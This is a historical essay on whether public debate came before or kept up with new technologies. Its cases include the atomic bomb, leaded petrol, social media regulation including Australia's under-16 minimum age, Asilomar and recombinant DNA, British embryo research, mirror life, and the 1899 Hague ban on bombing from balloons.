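A society can have decades of warning about a technology and still get no chance to act on it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel 31 years before the bombing of Hiroshima. Yet there was no public deliberation before the bombing. Public deliberation here means open discussion of whether and how to use a technology, beyond the developers and officials involved. Leaded petrol and social media, by contrast, spread publicly, and people objected to both early on, but governments took many years to do much about either.

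### The atomic bomb

Wells published *The World Set Free* in 1914. In the novel, aeroplanes drop "atomic bombs" on cities in a war of the 1950s, and the survivors set up a world government. Wells was looking about forty years ahead and expected almost everything to change.

But nobody in 1914 knew how to get the energy out of an atom, and leading physicists doubted anyone ever would. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had read Wells's novel the year before, saw a report of the speech and soon thought of a way to prove Rutherford wrong. If an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, those two can set off two more atoms, which set off four, and so on. Eighty doublings are enough to reach every atom in about half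 a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb they take around a millionth of a second.

Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this, but he patented the idea anyway, and in 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The first person to see how a bomb might work was therefore thinking hard about the future, but he decided the public shouldn't know about the idea.

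In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms, a process physicists called fission. They published the result in January 1939, and for a while anyone could read about atomic power in the newspapers. Szilard urged other physicists to stop publishing, and he drafted the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. By the end of 1940 American physicists were withholding most of their new results.

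The government then hid the project from almost everyone. When Harry Truman was a senator, the War Department refused to tell him what the work was for. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told him the whole story on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Truman became president. *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) reprints the memo Stimson used at that meeting. In it, he warned that the world's moral progress had not kept up with its technology, and that such a weapon might therefore destroy modern civilisation. Stimson, the official in charge of the bomb, thus believed something very close to Ogburn's theory of cultural lag, but still recommended using the bomb. He recalled that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard Roosevelt or any other responsible member of the government suggest not using it.

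Some insiders opposed secrecy. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr feared a nuclear arms race after the war. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter had pressed Roosevelt to meet Bohr, and Roosevelt had listened to him briefly.

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and rejected the idea of telling the world about the atomic bomb in order to reach an international agreement. Their short note survives as an enclosure to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The text in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* shows that they also wanted enquiries into Bohr's activities.

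On 30 September Bush and his colleague James Conant warned that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Their estimate was close, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise the president. The Nuclear Museum quotes its remit as including "later publicity", so the committee was to consider telling the public, but only afterwards. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, and on a war plant close to houses. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, later changed his mind about giving no warning.

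Ten days after that vote, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and chaired by James Franck, completed a secret memo. In the memo, *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They proposed showing the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island, after which the United States could use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

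The Franck Report mainly argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because other countries knew the basic physics, and that a surprise attack with the atomic bomb would make it much harder to persuade anyone to give up such weapons. Its political forecasts were better than its technical ones. It estimated that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be ten years away, but the test in New Mexico five weeks later was about that powerful.

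The memo existed in six copies, and the Espionage Act made it a crime to show one to an unauthorised person. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how project officials later inked out some of its sentences. The committee's scientific advisers, among them Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, replied on 16 June that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Stimson explained that the committee had considered a demonstration but had very few bombs to spare and feared that a dud would encourage Japan to fight on. These were serious reasons, but only a handful of people had the chance to consider them.

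An American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, eight weeks after the Franck Report. Most people learned that atomic bombs existed when Truman announced the attack sixteen hours later. Insiders had had more than six and a half years of warning since the discovery of fission, but voters could not have prepared for a weapon they didn't know about, however interested they were in the future.

It is less clear that voters would have stopped the atomic bombings. Franck and colleagues thought an informed public might refuse to use the bomb, because polls had found most Americans against using poison gas on Japan even if it shortened the war. But when Gallup asked Americans about the bombings in August, 85% approved. That poll doesn't support Franck's hope, though it also doesn't show what people would have said in June, because by August they knew that Japan was surrendering.

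### Open debate about the bomb

Once the bomb was no longer secret, governments could debate it openly, and in 1946 they did. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the debate from the American side. In March, a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, backed a plan for an international authority that would own the materials and plants needed to make atomic weapons. The authority's scientists would also develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes. The plan relied less on detecting violations than on limiting governments' means of committing them.

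Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the plan but added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the delegates on 14 June that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. Each order suited the country that proposed it. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked, while Gromyko's required it to give them up before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

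The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) dates the vote to 30 December, although the Department of Energy dates it to the 31st. The vote made little difference, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

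The failure in 1946 suggests that ending secrecy would not have been enough. The American and Soviet governments were both thinking about the long term, which was partly why neither would give way. Bohr might have replied that 1946 was too late, and that telling Stalin before Hiroshima would have created some trust. That is possible, but Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, even though Roosevelt and Churchill had kept it from their own voters. Secrecy explains why the public debate came late, but the rivalry probably had more effect on how it ended.

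### Leaded petrol

On 9 December 1921, engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped an engine from knocking, which happens when some of the fuel explodes before the flame reaches it. Preventing knocking let manufacturers build more powerful engines, and about three cubic centimetres of the additive treated a gallon of petrol. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but General Motors rushed the fuel to market, as The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021) recounts, under the name "Ethyl", which didn't mention lead.

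Drivers could buy leaded gasoline from February 1923. In October 1924, workers making the lead additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and become violent, and five of them died. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts the total at 17 or more deaths and hundreds of poisonings among refinery workers. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, and New York City and several other places banned the fuel. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925.

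So there was a public debate less than two years after the product went on sale, which is fast by most standards. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, pointed out that most public health experts of their day thought the controversy had begun in the 1970s. Kovarik argues more generally that people often fought over new technologies long before the 1960s, and that historians have overlooked these conflicts. If he is right, some technologies that seem to have spread without debate may have had debates that have since been forgotten.

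The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard, speaking for the manufacturer, called the additive an apparent "gift of God" that the country should not abandon out of fear. He and his colleagues said that better safety rules would protect workers and that nobody had shown harm to the public.

Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on workplace lead poisoning, replied that one could control conditions inside a factory but not on every street. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, thought the slow poisoning of the public was a bigger danger than the accidents. He had predicted that spring that the harm would build up too gradually for people to notice, and that by the time the government recognised the problem, almost everyone would be using leaded petrol and many cars would run on nothing else.

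Henderson correctly described entrenchment almost fifty years ahead of time. A technology becomes entrenched when people, firms and laws come to depend on it, which makes it hard to change.

Cumming appointed a committee of experts, who examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 they reported no good grounds for a ban, provided there were proper regulations, and sales resumed. They also warned that longer exposure might reveal harm they had missed, and asked for further research with public money, which Congress never provided.

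The result depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. Suppose a fuel seriously harms one in every 200 people exposed to it within two years. A test of 100 exposed people will find no victims about 61% of the time, but exposing all 115 million people in a country, roughly the American population in 1925, would seriously harm more than half a million. A small study that finds no harm is enough to keep the fuel on sale if critics have to prove harm, but nowhere near enough if the manufacturer has to prove safety.

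For the next four decades, most of the research came from scientists paid by the industry. The best known was Robert Kehoe, who ran a Cincinnati laboratory funded by the additive's makers. He argued that the body naturally contained some lead and could cope with it below a certain level. It was hard to prove him wrong, partly because nearly everyone was breathing the exhaust, so there was no unexposed population to compare them with. *Ethyl lead gas history* adds that executives falsely claimed there was no alternative to lead. General Motors' own engineers had prevented knocking with alcohol, but the fuel needed far more alcohol than lead, and the company could not have controlled the alcohol market.

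The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist outside the field who had trouble with stray lead while measuring the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that people in industrial countries carried far more lead than was natural. Congress passed a stronger Clean Air Act in 1970, and in 1973 the new Environmental Protection Agency set limits on lead in petrol. The industry sued and lost in 1976, when a federal court held that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm, reversing the position of 1925.

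The carmakers' interests had changed too. General Motors had sold its share of the additive business in 1962, and in the mid-1970s it began fitting catalytic converters to meet new smog rules. Lead ruins the converters, so the company that had introduced leaded petrol now needed unleaded. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

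The first national limits came 49 years after the refinery deaths, and the American phase-out took another 23. As with compensation for workplace accidents, the government took much longer to start acting than to finish.

More attention to the future would probably not have shortened that wait, because Hamilton and Henderson had already foreseen the danger and warned the right people. Cumming's committee had little evidence of harm to the public in 1925, and a careful official might have let sales resume. Leaving the follow-up research to the companies that sold the product is much harder to defend. Publicly funded independent studies would have cost little and might have saved decades, but they required a government willing to risk an unwelcome answer. Rosner and Markowitz found that officials and scientists were under pressure to play down the danger.

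### Social media

Facebook opened to students at Harvard in February 2004. Pew Research Center found that 5% of American adults used some form of social media in 2005, about half did in 2011, and 72% did in 2021. Social media spread openly, without any single decision to approve or forbid it. People joined one at a time, usually because their friends had.

Some important laws came before social media. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, which made businesses built on that material much less risky. This fits the pattern in Jasanoff's examples, where laws that help investors tend to come early. A 1998 law restricted the collection of data from children under 13, so most social media companies later set 13 as their minimum age. But companies could largely satisfy the law by asking for a date of birth. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety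 (2025), reported that as late as 2024, children under 13 could join most of the big platforms by giving a false age.

An early debate about social networking sites focused on sexual predators. In 2006 the US House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries with federal funding block the sites, mainly to protect children from predators. The bill died in the Senate. Few people were yet discussing whether an endless feed of posts might itself harm children, and they could hardly have done so in detail, because Facebook introduced its News Feed later that year and the Like button in 2009, and most teenagers didn't have smartphones until the 2010s. By the time social networking sites looked as they do now, hundreds of millions of people were using them.

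The first major laws aimed at the platforms arrived more than a decade after Facebook. A 2017 German law required large networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours. The European Union followed with the Digital Services Act in 2022, and Britain with the Online Safety Act in 2023. In November 2024 Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Parliament passed that law little more than a week after the government introduced it, and the public had about a day to send comments to the Senate's inquiry. Rosa's theory would predict this kind of rushed legislation after twenty years of delay.

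### Australia's minimum age

The age limit took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, but children and parents face no penalty. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers from families just before the law took effect with answers about three months later.

| | November–December 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
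| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who said most kids their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who said kids without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth. Most of those who kept one didn't need a workaround. The most common reason, given by 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 18.2% said the platform had guessed their age wrongly.

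The middle rows of the table may matter more in the long run. Children who give up social media lose touch with friends, but they lose much less if their friends give it up too. This kind of entrenchment depends on what people think everyone else is doing, and those beliefs had started to change. The last row is less encouraging, because some children seem to have kept using social media without their parents' knowledge.

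Later figures also suggest that the law has had little effect. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study in JAMA Pediatrics of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. By July 2026, 57 of them had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one, so at least 26 had done both. Their daily use was similar to that of a group the researchers surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, but *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites data from August showing that teenagers' use of TikTok had fallen by only one percentage point.

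The companies say they are complying. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had removed access to more than 750,000 accounts by August, and to 1.5 million in the first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. Meta would prefer phone makers or app stores to check each user's age once for all apps. There is a good practical case for that, though it would also shift the work and the blame from Meta to them.

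In response, the government proposed in June to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October the regulator was preparing to sue over five services, including YouTube and Snapchat, but had not yet filed a case. In November the country's highest court heard challenges to the law itself (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

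### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in anxiety and depression among teenagers since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in the journal *Nature* that most studies find weak or mixed links, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

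In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski examined surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. This small figure covers all screens and averages over everyone, so it would barely reflect serious harm from social media to one girl in fifty. Comparing users with non-users could also miss harm that affects both, such as when a whole class stops meeting after school.

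Facebook's early history allows a better test because the site opened to American colleges one after another. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin showed in 2022 that students' mental health got slightly worse after Facebook reached their college, compared with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. This is good evidence that Facebook caused some harm to those students. But they were adults using an early version of the site on computers, so the result may not apply to a 13-year-old using TikTok on a phone.

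Australia's experience can't yet settle the argument. Most children in eSafety's survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65.4% thought the law had not affected them. However, most of those who had accounts before the law still had them. If losing an account raised a child's wellbeing by five points out of a hundred, and one child in ten lost one, the average would rise by only half a point. The children were also a few months older and at a different point in the school year, and the survey had no comparison group without the law.

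Companies hold some of the most useful evidence. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. These self-reports don't establish that Instagram was the cause, but outsiders couldn't discuss the finding until Haugen leaked it. As with Kehoe's laboratory, the firms that earned money from the product were also in the best position to study it.

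More attention to the future might have helped more here than with lead. Nobody in 2004 could have foreseen today's feeds in detail, but people could easily have predicted that children would lie about their age and that researchers would one day want data. Rules on both would have been far easier to introduce when the platforms had a few million users, although strict age checks would also have reduced adults' privacy. Legislators would have had to impose these rules on a popular new industry before anyone could show much harm, and the companies had a strong reason to resist, because they earned more from advertising when more people spent longer on their sites. The Australian results are consistent with this. Parliament did act, and about two-thirds of parents supported the law, but three months later half of the children who still had accounts said the platform hadn't asked how old they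 were.

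## When did debate come before the technology or keep up with it?

Debate has sometimes come before a technology or kept up with it, but it hasn't always worked. In 1974 biologists stopped some of the most exciting experiments in their field while they assessed the dangers. Britain limited how long researchers could grow human embryos decades before anyone could reach the limit. Scientists are now trying to prevent the creation of an organism that nobody can yet make. Governments also banned bombing from the air before the aeroplane existed, but that ban failed.

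### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different organisms. By the early 1970s, researchers could cut DNA with enzymes so that its ends stuck to other pieces cut the same way. This let them join a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. They had already used this method to put frog genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

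The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to engineer *E. coli* to carry DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg postponed that part of the work.

In April 1974 Berg and a few colleagues met at MIT, and on 26 July they published a letter in Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, they asked for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other joined the genes of animal viruses to plasmids. For other animal DNA they advised only caution. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had led the first gene-cloning experiments a year earlier, also signed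 the letter.

Many scientists protested the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. TIME's *DOOMSDAY* compared the pause with the physicists' attempt in 1939 to stop publishing atomic research. But the physicists continued their experiments, while the biologists stopped theirs and publicly explained why.

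The pause lasted until an international conference at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues summarised the conference for the US National Academy of Sciences in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Physical precautions included sealed cabinets and laboratories kept at low air pressure, while biological ones relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

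The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. For some of the riskier experiments, the guidelines required bacteria so weakened that no more than about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture can hold a billion bacteria, so a small spill might still leave ten alive, and the guidelines therefore also required physical barriers. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants, but private companies didn't have to follow the rules.

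Critics thought the scientists had defined the problem too narrowly. *Asilomar Goes Underground* points out that by the time the scientists met at Asilomar, they were no longer asking whether the research should go ahead, but under what conditions. Some lawyers and journalists attended, but Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had made public policy in private.

People outside the conference had a different worry, the cloning and redesign of human beings, which they had been arguing about since the 1960s. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how many of them saw recombinant DNA as a first step toward this. The New York Times wrote in 1975 of possible "armies of obedient slaves". Biologists could fairly reply that gut bacteria had little to do with such fears, but the public's concern was also reasonable, and the participants at Asilomar did not answer it.

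The conference also largely ignored biological weapons. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* links this to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against such weapons. The omission was serious because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

Commercialization began sooner than the conference had allowed for. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out.

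The public got a say when Harvard planned a new laboratory for moderately risky experiments. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings, asked for a halt to such work in the city, and appointed a review board of residents who were not specialists. After hearing months of evidence, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the council made those safeguards law in February 1977. The process caused a delay of about seven months, and the residents reached much the same conclusion as the scientists. This suggests the organisers of Asilomar had less to fear from a wider debate than they may have thought.

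Nobody has traced a disease outbreak to recombinant bacteria, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years. Perhaps the precautions worked, but many of the scientists involved later decided that the danger had been small. The pause shows that researchers can stop work over a possible danger to the public, but it is weaker evidence that stopping prevented any harm.

### Embryo research in Britain

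Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported in 1969 that they had fertilised human eggs outside the body. Two years later Edwards and the lawyer David Sharpe published an article in Nature on the social questions this raised. But the British government did little until after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in July 1978. In 1982 the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and a developmental biologist, Anne McLaren.

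IVF often produces more embryos than a patient can use, and researchers wanted to study the rest. Some people thought an embryo had the same moral standing as a child, while others thought it was only a cluster of cells. The committee could not settle the disagreement and looked for a rule that most people could accept.

In July 1984 the Warnock committee recommended that researchers need a licence to work on human embryos, and that growing one for more than 14 days after fertilisation be a crime. The "primitive streak", a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about day 15. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so one could argue that it is not yet a particular individual. Warnock also wanted a fixed number of days so that inspectors could check compliance, which they couldn't do with a rule based on moral standing.

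Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specially for it. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban the research, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and patients then spent five years making the case for the research, mostly by explaining how it could help infertile couples and families with inherited diseases. In April 1990 MPs supported research by 364 votes to 193, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November.

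The government set up the committee four years after Louise Brown's birth, and the Act took another eight. With industrial accidents and leaded petrol, by contrast, governments took much longer to start acting than to finish. Doctors had been using IVF for twelve years by the time of the Act, so the law came late for IVF itself.

The debate over embryo research came in time, partly by luck. In the 1980s, embryos in the laboratory died well before day 14, so a 14-day limit on growing them barely restricted researchers. A voluntary licensing body, which the medical profession set up in 1985, also oversaw the research while Parliament debated. Scientists first grew human embryos for 12 or 13 days in 2016, and stopped because of the 14-day limit. By then the rule was familiar in many countries. Some scientists now want to extend it, and Britain's regulator has suggested 28 days.

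Parliament did not anticipate cloning when it passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but the method that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 replaces an egg's nucleus and involves no fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that cloned human embryos therefore fell outside the Act, and within three weeks Parliament rushed through a ban on implanting them. Higher courts later decided that the Act had covered cloned embryos after all.

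### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life would be an organism with every one of these reversed. Evolution can't produce one, because all the molecules would have to flip at the same time, but a laboratory might.

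In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium that entered through a cut or the gut. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. It would have trouble using food with the wrong handedness, but *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and a mirror version should too.

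If all this is right, one accident could lead to fatal infections in people, animals and plants, with no way to recall the bacteria. Adamala and colleagues admitted that their analysis was uncertain. But most of the 38 scientists were initially sceptical that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, and some had regarded making them as a long-term goal. That makes their warning more credible than one from people who had always disliked the idea.

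The people who signed the 2024 warning about mirror life thought the ability to create it was at least a decade away. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives the same range. These estimates are not fully independent, because Matthew Nicotra, who co-wrote the guide for the think tank RAND, also signed the warning. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeats the estimate of at least a decade and draws heavily on the warning.

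The scientists first discussed the danger in small private meetings (Noema, *The Doomsday Organism*), then published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. In June 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference on the risks, and that year a UNESCO bioethics committee called for a moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, to prepare for regulation.

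The first government funding rule on mirror life came in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The policy mentions these organisms only in a footnote to a wider ban on making pathogens more dangerous. Researchers who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. But according to another footnote, extending the prohibition to everyone in the United States would require further legislation. No government had yet passed a law against mirror life, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute over the policy.

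Including mirror life in this wider policy may prove a mistake. Few people defend making mirror bacteria, but many microbiologists object to the rest of the policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology thinks the policy will make the country worse at responding to outbreaks. If a later administration withdraws the policy because of these objections, the mirror-life rule could go with it.

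The policy also cuts off federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern", which Huxiu says include China. Three days after the policy's release, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) gave nearly the opposite advice in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They want American scientists to work openly with China, because a mirror organism from any country would threaten all countries and secrecy would breed suspicion. They also warn against waiting to see how the technology develops, since it might already be too late once the first experiment succeeds.

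Scientists agree much less about where research towards mirror life should stop. At a September 2025 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the chemist Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, so a mirror one could help to build a whole mirror cell. It could also make drugs that last longer, because the body has difficulty breaking down mirror molecules. Another participant thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk, and others stressed how little evidence there was about whether mirror cells could survive in nature.

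Adamala and colleagues would allow most research on mirror molecules, but would stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or the full set of mirror proteins a cell needs. That is probably about right if the danger is anything like what they describe, since it gives up little of medical value. Every country with a good enough laboratory would also have to follow these limits.

So far this has mostly been a debate among experts. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisory committee includes eleven of the warning's 38 signatories, asked the National Academies to hold the workshop. The participants still disagreed openly, so the fund hardly controlled the result. But Kennedy could have made much the same complaint here as he did about Asilomar.

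### Bombs from balloons

The earliest rule in any of these cases, and the least successful, was a declaration that governments adopted at the first Hague Peace Conference in July 1899. It was against dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", a phrase that covered aeroplanes four years before the Wright brothers flew one.

The delegates had some precedent, since Austrian forces had sent unmanned balloons carrying bombs over Venice in 1849, with little effect. Russia wanted a permanent ban. William Crozier, an American delegate and army officer, persuaded the conference to limit it to five years. He argued that balloonists couldn't aim, so their bombs would kill civilians for no military gain, but that later aircraft might strike accurately and shorten wars.

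Crozier had some reason to want evidence before giving up a weapon for good. But the ban would lapse unless governments renewed it, and by then they would know what they were giving up. It took effect in 1900 and expired in 1905.

When governments met again in 1907, airships could carry heavy loads and aeroplanes could fly. Britain and the United States signed a renewed declaration, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not. The declaration applied only as long as every country in a war had accepted it, which made it almost useless in a war among the great powers.

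On 1 November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, Giulio Gavotti threw four small bombs from his aeroplane at camps near Tripoli. This did not break the declaration, because Italy had not signed it. Less than three years later, German airships were bombing Belgian cities.

People had imagined aerial bombing. In Wells's 1908 novel *The War in the Air*, German airships bomb New York. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons was easy to accept because such bombing was of little use, and governments abandoned the ban as soon as aircraft became useful.

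Mirror life could face this problem too. Nobody has much use for mirror bacteria now, but Kalra and colleagues worry that someone might believe they could control them as a weapon. The main difference from bombers is that mirror bacteria could also kill the people who released them. Governments that believe scientists about this danger have a much better reason to keep a ban.

### Seven cases side by side

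The table compares these four cases with the atomic bomb, leaded petrol and social media. A "credible warning" means that someone with relevant knowledge pointed to a particular problem, so novels don't count. A "binding rule" can be a condition attached to public funding, although that is weaker than a law.

| Case | First credible warning | First use | First wide public debate | First binding rule |
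|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | 1973 | 1976 | 1976 (US grants), 1977 (Cambridge law) |
| Embryo research in Britain | 1971 | 1969 (research), 1978 (birth) | 1978 (IVF), 1984 (research) | 1990 |
| Mirror life | 2024 | None yet | None yet, mostly experts | 2026 (US federal funding) |
| Bombing from the air | 1899 | 1849 (balloons), 1911 (aeroplanes) | About 1908 | 1900 (lapsed in 1905) |
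| Atomic bomb | 1939 | 1945 | 1945 | 1959 (Antarctica), 1963 (most tests) |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1923 | 1924 | 1924 (local bans), 1973 (US limits) |
| Social media | 2006 | 2004 | 2006 (predators), by 2021 (mental health) | 2017 (illegal posts), 2024 (minimum age) |

Several of these dates are debatable. For example, scientists had talked informally about the dangers of mirror life for decades, but nobody had analysed them thoroughly before 2024.

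An early warning wasn't enough. Governments had twelve years between the Hague declaration and Gavotti's flight, while biologists had only two between Pollack's telephone call and the first gene cloning. A quick public debate wasn't enough either, since Americans were arguing about leaded petrol within two years of it going on sale.

The cases that went well have several things in common. In 1974, only a few laboratories could splice genes, and most of the American ones relied on the same public funders. The danger was easy to picture, the scientists raised it themselves, and companies had hardly started investing. Mirror life is similar in all these ways. Embryo research fits less well because many researchers resisted limits at first, but they worked in a small number of clinics and laboratories that inspectors could visit.

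But several of the failures also had most of these features. Only a few companies made the lead additive, and the public could read about the workers it killed. A few governments built the atomic bomb, nobody was selling it, and some of the scientists who worked on it asked for restraint.

The two groups differ more clearly in how much the people who had to agree to restraint would have had to give up. Biologists lost a few months to Berg's pause, and the 14-day limit barely restricted them until 2016. Mirror bacteria, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, seem to lack substantial benefits, whereas some people in the early nuclear age hoped to use nuclear explosives for large-scale digging. By contrast, General Motors would have had to give up a very profitable product, and the American government a weapon it hoped would end a war. The air powers of 1907 would have had to trust their rivals.

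If it matters this much what people give up by keeping a limit, the best time to agree on one is before anyone has a strong reason to cross it. The Hague declaration shows that agreeing early isn't enough either. The 14-day limit held after researchers had a reason to cross it, perhaps because Parliament had made it permanent and created a regulator to enforce it, while the balloon ban had an expiry date and no enforcer.

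### Why famous cases are a biased sample

Seven cases can suggest an explanation, but they can't test it, especially when they were chosen because they are famous. People remember technologies that caused disasters and a few debates that scientists are proud of. They mostly forget technologies that nobody debated and that did no harm, and debates about dangers that never appeared.

This can make early debate seem to work even if it does nothing. Suppose people debate 40 of 100 new technologies early and don't debate the other 60, and a tenth of each group ends in disaster. That gives four disasters after an early debate and six without one. Now suppose historians write about all ten disasters but only two of the technologies that turned out well, both of which were debated early. In their books, a third of the debated technologies and none of the others end well, although in reality 90% of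 each group did.

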